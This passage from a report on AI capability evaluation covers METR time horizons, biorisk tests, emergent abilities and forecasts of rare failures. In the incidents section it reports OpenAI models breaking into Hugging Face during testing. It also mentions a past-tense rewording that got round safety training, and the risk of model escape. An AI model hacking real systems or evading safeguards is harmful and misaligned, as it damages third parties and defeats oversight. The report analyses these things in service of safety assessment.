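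A wide safety buffer solves part of this problem. It can cover weak elicitation if developers know roughly how large the error is, and it can cover a narrow gap if they act on an earlier precursor. But in the 2024 example, if 71% had been the dangerous level, a developer would have had to act when the model scored 5%. A buffer that wide would stop many harmless models. A buffer also doesn't help if the precursor appears at the same time as the danger, or if there is no test whose pass mark a developer could lower.

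Barnett and Thiergart recommend much more conservative limits than would be needed if tests were reliable. They want developers to stop when a model crosses a limit, and to resume only when they can make a principled case that continuing is safe. They admit nobody knows exactly how conservative the limits need to be. They also expect commercial pressure to apply quick fixes or to claim that the science is too young to justify a halt. They therefore recommend precautions that developers can take without waiting for a test result, such as stronger security against theft or escape and continuous monitoring for signs of misalignment.

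## The case that automated tests make risks look too large or too near

Weak elicitation makes models look weaker than they are, but some researchers worry more that automated tests make them look stronger. Developers train models on the kinds of task that a computer can score, so the models' scores may rise faster than their usefulness for other work. A developer who extrapolates from the trend in scores would then expect dangerous models too soon, or treat a model as dangerous only because it does well on tests.

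### Tasks that a computer can score

Before a computer can score a task, someone has to define the goal exactly, gather everything the model needs in one place and write a check that separates success from failure. Much human work doesn't fit this description. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on one another and on other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

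The program that scores a test can also be used to train a model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. METR (2026) discussed this in a January note on the limits of its time horizons, which measure how long a task can be, in the time it takes skilled humans, for a model to complete it half the time. Any task that a computer can score can become a training environment. To keep such tasks from overstating real-world performance at all, METR would have to make them more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training, which it described as hard to do.

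*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leading platforms for running benchmarks are also training platforms. A model may therefore practise on tasks very similar to those the test-makers held back, and benefit from this without having seen the test.

Average scores also hide unreliability. According to METR's note, some work is worth handing to an AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. A model that completes each step of a job 90% of the time will complete a ten-step job only about 35% of the time. Several of Kapoor's co-authors found in earlier work that the reliability of AI agents had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

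The more someone loses with each failed attempt, the more unreliability reduces the risk. An attacker who searches software for flaws can discard 99 failed attempts with little loss. Someone trying to grow a virus loses time and materials with each failure, and may attract attention.

### The dispute over METR's graph

METR's graph of time horizons, which shows exponential growth, is probably the best-known evidence that AI is advancing quickly. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph.

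Some of Witkin's evidence comes from METR, whose researchers acknowledged that their tasks involve no other agents, rarely punish a single mistake and mostly take place in settings that change only when the model acts. They also rated the tasks for "messiness", and no model in the original study, from early 2025, succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin adds that about a third of the task families he could identify in the main set have public solutions, which models may have memorised.

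He mainly objects to the human times that define the scale. METR had about three successful attempts per task in that set, mostly by people its staff knew, whom it paid by the hour. On tasks from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired programmers. A model that completes a "five-hour" task may therefore be doing what an engineer who knows the code could do in one hour.

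Defenders of the graph reply that an error of the same proportion on every task would leave the trend unchanged. Witkin answers that the error probably grows with task length, because expertise saves more time on long tasks. Suppose that in one year models progress from tasks timed at 1 hour to tasks timed at 8 hours, which is three doublings. If experts would take a quarter of the time on both, the progress is from 15 minutes to 2 hours, which is still three doublings. But if experts would take 1 hour on the short tasks and 2 hours on the long ones, there has been only one doubling, and a forecast based on three would put later milestones much too early.

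METR argues in its note that this kind of error would have little effect on the long-run trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the times were right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, the true range would be a factor of 1,000, or 10 doublings. A doubling time of seven months would then become a little over nine months. However, METR also reports a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

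Witkin's criticism is therefore strongest for the most recent part of the trend. He gives good reasons to distrust the hours assigned to a particular model, but he offers no alternative growth rate and doesn't show that progress is slow. His article is about software engineering and doesn't test whether any estimate of a dangerous ability is too high.

### Biology questions and biological weapons

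In 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis by Ho and Berg (2025) for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the tests behind such judgements at eight companies. Automatically scored question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly reached near-maximum scores on most of the public question sets.

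Ho and Berg found that several of these tests were very different from the work of making a weapon. One requires the model to find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. They had a higher opinion of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical troubleshooting. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But outscoring them does not show that a model can teach a novice the manual skills that come from practice, or help the novice get into a well-equipped laboratory unnoticed.

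Ho and Berg therefore regard a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and a high score as ambiguous. They conclude that the tests do not give strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they don't conclude that the models can't. They point out that virologists do not rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

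They also think Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding the safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out. Better evidence would probably require laboratory trials, which they suggest companies could run every six months or so. Such trials could also mislead, for instance if they ended before a determined attacker would give up.

### Ability, adoption and harm

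In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and their adoption. Each happens at its own speed, and benchmarks measure only the first. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. A computer can easily check whether a model has sorted legal requests into the right categories, but drafting a court filing, which matters far more to the profession, is harder to score because it has no single correct answer.

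Forecasts can have the same weakness. The forecasting site Metaculus asked when AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity", which it defined by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance that this would happen by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reaching this milestone would not even show whether AI could replace professional workers.

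"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. The paper accepts that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but argues that people can limit how much power AI systems acquire. If so, a test of capability alone would overstate the risk of catastrophe. In one set of persuasion tests, for example, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. Since people often donate willingly, success on these tests is weak evidence that a model could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

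Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that these predictions have already proved false or soon will. Even if the reply is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the earlier persuasion tests still holds, because participants in those tests had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded.

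In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that the argument about slow adoption is limited to jobs and the economy. An attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. For misuse, they focus on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Biological attacks still require materials, equipment and practical know-how, so a high test score can make that danger look too near. Slow adoption by businesses gives much less reason to expect a delay in cyberattacks.

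### How test-makers choose the scale

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks a model passes, so it depends on how many tasks of each difficulty the makers include. Suppose one model can do only the easy tasks, its successor can do the easy and medium ones, and a third can do them all. The table shows their scores on two benchmarks of 100 tasks.

| Benchmark | First model | Second model | Third model |
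|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy, 60 medium, 20 hard | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 easy, 20 medium, 60 hard | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Progress seems to leap forward and then slow down on the first benchmark, but to speed up on the second. Both benchmarks rank the models correctly, but the sizes of the gaps between scores depend on which tasks the makers chose. If all 60 medium tasks on the first benchmark depend on one skill, a model that learns it gains 60 points at once.

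This is a problem for a safety buffer measured in points. If a developer leaves a 10-point buffer because earlier models gained 10 points between tests, it assumes that the next 10 points represent a similar gain in ability. They could represent much more or much less, so the danger could be nearer or further away than the developer expects.

The way developers choose benchmark tasks may make progress look fast. METR's note says that most benchmark developers, METR included, mainly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. If they guess correctly, scores will rise from near the bottom to near the top in about that time, even if the hardest task is far from anything dangerous.

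Human working time is a more natural unit than points, but test-makers still have to choose the tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it acknowledged that it had no rigid selection criteria and that the new tasks slightly changed what it was estimating.

### When an overestimate is still useful

A test that exaggerates present ability can still support a good forecast. If real-world ability always lags a year behind test performance, the trend in scores shows the right speed, and the forecaster only has to add a year. With exponential growth, even a large exaggeration shifts the forecast date by a limited amount. If a measure always overstates ability tenfold and doubles every seven months, real ability will reach a given level about 23 months after the measure does, because a tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings.

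METR's note makes a similar case. Its author stands by the long-run growth rate and a rough date for month-long tasks, but warns against taking any one model's figure too seriously. This reply works only if the gap between tests and real work is stable. If developers increasingly train models on tasks that resemble the tests, the gap may widen, and the trend will then overstate how fast ability is growing as well as its current level.

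So far, some forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee says that software engineering forecasts made on January 14, 2026 already looked "much too conservative" the following month. But those forecasts were partly about METR's own tests, so the error is better evidence of fast progress on tests than of growing danger.

Kapoor and colleagues also give reasons why benchmarks can underestimate AI. A model may fail because a website asks it to prove it is human, or because evaluators can't afford to let it work for long on hundreds of tasks. An average score also doesn't show the best a model can do with a large budget and occasional human help.

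Precautionary thresholds and safety buffers are meant to trigger early, so an overestimate that leads to safeguards that impose little burden is not necessarily a failure. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments need a stronger justification for restrictions based on harms that have not yet happened, because those restrictions burden companies and ordinary users as well as attackers. Once a test is saturated, every later model passes it, so developers also cannot use it to tell which model is the first to pose a real danger.

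### What the incidents of 2026 show

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reported sceptics' doubts about Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered dangerous enough to justify a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. In July, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also discusses a May incident involving the software repository RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

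The Hugging Face attack does not show whether Anthropic exaggerated the abilities of a different model. But people who think tests overstate risk must accept that models can use skills from cybersecurity tests against real companies. Hacking is unusually well suited to automated training, because a program can check whether an attempt gained access, and failed attempts often use few resources. The models attacked during OpenAI's own testing, so slow adoption by customers provided no protection.

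The attack is much weaker evidence about biological weapons, which still require physical work. It is also a single case that doesn't show how often models would succeed, so it cannot establish that forecasts based on average scores were accurate.

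## Can a larger model's abilities be predicted from smaller ones?

Developers can predict a larger model's *loss* quite well from smaller models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and it falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A risk forecast must also predict what the larger model will be able to do, which is harder. Scores on particular tasks often stay flat while the loss falls, and then rise steeply. Researchers disagree about whether the steep rise comes from the models or from the way testers score them.

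### Why abilities seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. It concludes that such abilities cannot be predicted just by extrapolating from smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply until 68 billion.

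Scores that stay flat as models grow have misled researchers before. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, which did clearly better than chance.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and many tests give credit only if every token is right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰.

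| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

A tester who counts only perfect answers sees almost no progress at first, even when counting correct steps would show steady improvement. The first model would probably score zero on 100 questions if only perfect answers counted.

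Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they kept the same answers but counted how many digits were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

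Wei and his co-authors had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved while scores were still near chance. But they could not tell from this how large a model had to be before its score would rise.

### When harm needs every step

A finer metric helps a forecaster because it changes earlier. Suppose three successive models get 50%, 60% and 70% of steps right on a ten-step task. Their scores for the whole task are 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.8%. If the step scores keep rising at the same rate, the next two models will get 80% and 90% of steps right and score 11% and 35% on the whole task. A forecaster who extends the last whole-task gain in a straight line would predict only about 5% and 7%.

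The danger can still rise abruptly when the finer metric rises gradually. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters in practice may be all-or-nothing. If an attack requires all ten steps to succeed, an attacker using the first model in the table almost always fails, while one using the third succeeds about a third of the time. Small errors in predicting the step score also become large errors in predicting the attack's success rate. A forecaster who predicts 85% per step when the true rate is 90% will expect the attack to succeed 20% of the time instead of 35%.

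The all-or-nothing calculation assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. Suppose instead that the attacker can tell when a step has failed and can try it up to three times. A model that succeeds half the time on each try will then get through a step 87.5% of the time and through all ten 26% of the time, compared with 0.1% before. This describes hacking better than growing a virus, because failed hacking attempts often lose the attacker little. An all-or-nothing score can therefore make a danger look further away than it is, even when the harm requires every step.

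### Jumps that remain under finer metrics

Some jumps remain when testers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined MMLU, the set of exam questions from many subjects, and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test. It compared ordinary accuracy with two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gives to the correct answer. All three began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also found a jump on MMLU with a continuous measure.

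A score can be hard to predict even when progress is smooth. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the difficulty to the wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the right option has doubled, but the larger model picks the wrong one. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

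They measured how much this matters on five families of models. In one set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training computation (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Using the Brier score, a continuous measure based on squared errors, restored almost none of the lost predictability. A smooth metric can therefore remove an apparent jump and still be a poor basis for forecasts.

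Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow is still contested, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that strict scoring can make gradual gains look sudden, but reports abrupt changes in small models even under continuous measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that is sudden under one metric and gradual under another should count as emergent. For a developer, that label matters less than whether any measure available today could have been used to predict the ability.

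### How far ahead predictions have worked

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted a curve to their results. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation, and recorded these predictions before training ended.

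For the programming forecast, OpenAI estimated how often a model would solve each problem over many attempts and averaged the logarithms of those rates, rather than counting the problems each model solved. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. The predictions were accurate for most levels of difficulty, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

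OpenAI says it left out the 15 hardest problems because very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. Without reliable estimates, it had nothing to extrapolate from. A dangerous ability that current models almost never show would be hard to predict for the same reason. The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so a forecaster who extended it would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail.

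A later test found that predictions held over a smaller gap in computation. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted the score of the model trained with the most computation in a public family, Pythia, from models trained with less. The forecasts were useful when those models had used at least about a hundredth of its computation. When they had all used less than that, the error grew and the fitted curve became unreliable. The test covered one family and one benchmark, so a hundredfold gap is not a general limit. But the models differed mainly in scale, which should have made prediction easier than it is for a developer that also changes its data and methods.

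Snell and colleagues tackled the harder case in which every available model is still guessing. They found that fine-tuning a small model on examples of a task brings the rise in scores forward to weaker models, and that more examples bring it further forward. Their method has three steps:

1. fine-tune small models on different amounts of task data;
2. record the loss at which scores start to rise for each amount;
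3. fit a curve and extend it back to the few examples that a prompt would contain.

On four benchmarks whose outcome they already knew, the researchers could in some cases predict the rise in performance from models trained with a quarter of the computation at which it occurred. This gave a warning that the ordinary score did not. But the warning is short, since under Anthropic's earlier policy computation could increase by the same factor of four between tests. The method also needs examples of the task, often a few hundred, so it cannot predict a model's ability to carry out wholly new kinds of attack.

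Another approach, observational scaling laws, avoids training new models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced it in 2024, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) adapted it. Forecasters collect the benchmark scores of many public models and combine them into a few numbers. One of these numbers accounts for about 80% of the variation between models, so it serves as a rough measure of general ability. They then fit an S-shaped curve that links this measure to the score on a particular benchmark.

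With this method, a forecaster can use models from many developers, including those that keep their training computation secret. But to predict how a new family of models will do on one test, the forecaster first needs the family's results on other tests. Forecasts from computation alone also tend to be too low because they ignore improvements in methods between families. This weakness has become more important as developers improve models through reasoning and later training.

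### What a clean test says about rare failures

A developer may also need to know how often the *same* model will do something rare once millions of people use it. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each trial, the chance that it never misbehaves in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without misbehavior the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

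For 1,000 clean trials, this upper bound is 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true number may be zero, but the test does not show that. To lower the bound to three failures, the developer would need 10 million clean trials. These bounds hold only if the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will ask.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each trial by estimating a prompt's elicitation probability, which is its chance of drawing out a harmful answer. They estimate it by repeating the prompt many times or by reading the probabilities that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. Two sets of 1,000 prompts may both produce no harmful answers, even though the worst prompt in one set has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one and the worst in the other has a one-in-50 chance.

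They then use the most dangerous prompts to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. They assume that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and a factor of two-thirds.

| Number of prompts | Negative logarithm (base 10) of the worst prompt's probability | Chance that the worst prompt works on one try |
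|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | About 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would see only the first two rows and would have to extrapolate the others.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of settings, this fell to 72%, and the average error was about fiftyfold on a logarithmic scale, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. It therefore tends to overestimate slightly, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release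 a model.

Many unlikely failures can also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one will is about 86%. The 3/n rule allows for this, and elicitation probabilities let a developer estimate that chance.

The extrapolation assumes that the pattern among the ten most dangerous test prompts continues among untried prompts. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of prompts from the same source, but real attackers adapt. A new kind of prompt, such as the past-tense rewording that got round some models' safety training, could be far more dangerous than any prompt on the curve. The researchers also tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 tests to 10 million uses is a ten-thousandfold increase, and deployed models can receive billions of queries a day.

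*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related method and reports reliable forecasts for prompts outside the test set. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds some level of risk, the chance that 1,000 new prompts include at least one like it is 63%. The experiment used 30% of 7,725 prompts to forecast the other 70%, so the forecast covered a set only a little more than twice the size of the test set.

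These methods extrapolate only to more uses of the same model, so a developer that trains a more capable successor has to estimate the elicitation probabilities again.

### Forecasts for 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for AI agents on three difficult benchmarks. They first compared six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. The two best methods used a model's release date to predict its general ability, and general ability to predict its score. Their typical errors were 8 and 9.5 percentage points for the leading models. Some of these trial forecasts covered periods as short as two months, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over a year or more.

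The researchers made one set of forecasts for models with a simple set-up and another for models with the best public software built around them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public software.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple set-up | Forecast for January 2026, best set-up | Forecast date for a high score (95% range) |
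|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73, where 1 is an expert's score | None | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The first two dates are for the best set-up. The range for RE-Bench covers almost eight years, so a developer could hardly use it to plan when safeguards must be ready.

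The outcome for SWE-bench Verified is partly known. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. This suggests that by February 2026 models were solving most of the other 72%, well above the forecast of 54%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pimpale and colleagues meant 54% as a conservative estimate for a simple set-up. They had warned that both this forecast and their higher one might be too low, since their method didn't account for models that reason for longer before answering.

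The higher forecast had a different fault, which was that its curve assumed a perfect model would score 100%. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem might have scored only 84%. A model could still have reached 87%, for instance by remembering solutions from its training data, but the last few points would then have reflected memory more than skill.

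ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026, shows how quickly a near-zero score can change. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve all of the environments and that the highest score by a leading AI model was 0.5%. The foundation's later results pages, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, report scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on July 24 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, using the foundation's standard set-up.

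The 0.5% score alone gave almost no warning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use an S-shaped curve to relate a model's score to the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. At the bottom of the curve, large gains in ability barely change the score. The gain that lifts one model from 0.5% to 1.3% would lift another from 38% to 62%. Ho and colleagues add that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because these have few high scores to fit the curve to. A forecaster who relied on that estimate would expect models to succeed later than they would.

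By July, a forecaster could have done better. A straight line through the March and July scores gives about 40% for September 3. An S-curve through the same two scores gives between 60% and 68%, depending on which day in March the forecaster counts from. The S-curve forecast is very close to the result, but two points cannot show that the curve is right, and it is easy to choose a good curve once the result is known.

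The straight line can also overstate progress. A line through the July and September scores reaches 100% in about seven weeks, when the S-curve would be at about 89%. Extending raw scores therefore tends to understate progress at the bottom of the curve and overstate it near the top. When developers are worried about a new danger, current models are usually at the bottom, where they almost always fail.

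Neither curve accounts for elicitation. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working context. Even a forecast that accurately predicted the trend in standard scores would have missed this 37-point difference.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, and scores on a weapons or hacking test might not rise as fast as its scores did. But if a developer had set a threshold of 50% on a test with the same history, its best model in March would have scored 49.5 points below the threshold. A later model would have crossed it within six months, and the developer would have had little reason to hurry based on the score in the first month.

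## How one measure, task length, yields different forecasts

Models saturate most benchmarks within a few years, and forecasters can't compare scores across benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explained in 2025 that this left forecasters with many short curves instead of one long one. METR's time horizon offered a way around this by rating models on the length of the tasks they can complete, so a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025 can appear on the same graph.

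Forecasters soon relied heavily on METR's task-length measure. Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors poring over the graph alongside AI researchers. But people who accept METR's data can disagree by years about when models will reach a given horizon.

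### From human times to a trend line

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the shortest take a person about a second. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
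2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, now six times each, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of a task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models by release date, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

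The curve in step 3 gives the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) as (h/t)ᵇ, where h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

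### Which years to count

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A common milestone is a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, 3.8 doublings short of that milestone, but Lee points out that the 95% confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours. The table shows how many months after Opus 4.6's release models would reach the milestone.

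| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| 131 days | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 89 days | 15 | 11 | 4 |

The central estimates in the table run from early 2027 to early 2028. Starting from the trend line instead of the newest model can reduce the uncertainty about the starting point, because the line draws on many models. METR's note on the limits of time horizons gives a long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, which puts month-long tasks in 2030. That is later than any of the central estimates, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 was already above the long-run trend.

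METR published these doubling times before it found a mistake in its curve fitting. On March 3, 2026, it corrected the regularization, a setting that discourages extreme curves, which lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The effect on the trend is probably small. With an 89-day doubling time, horizons double about 8.2 times in two years. Lowering only the last value by 20% removes a third of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

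The recent trend may also look fast because some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

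Leading models crossed that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of 40 minutes. A trend that starts in 2024 includes part of it. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Over the next 14 months, the horizon doubled 4.2 times, or about once every 100 days, to reach 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. Given the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time could be anywhere from 64 to 147 days, which is still shorter than in the full series.

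The commentary *METR Time Horizons* put the faster pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Developers can quickly multiply a small reinforcement learning budget, but once it is a large share of total spending, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

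Others expect growth to speed up. METR's note says growth may eventually outpace an exponential, because an AI that could do any job a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours and the next doubling takes 89 days. If every later doubling also takes 89 days, the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about 22 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it will reach 2,000 hours in 16 months and become infinite after 29 months. If each takes 10% more, it will reach 2,000 hours in 30 months. METR's note says that changing only the assumption about how doubling times change in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. The data so far provide little evidence about which assumption is right.

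### The success bar and the human clock

METR also reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and the 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings. A forecaster who requires 80% success will therefore expect a month-long horizon later than one who requires 50%, by six months if the horizon doubles every 89 days and by 13 months if it doubles every 196.

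In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the alarm over Mythos, calling a 50% success rate a low bar and pointing out that nobody had data for 95% or 99%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects similar trends at higher success rates. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR calculates both horizons from one fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the model's 80% horizon can fall, even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

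METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its present tasks. METR estimates in its note that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

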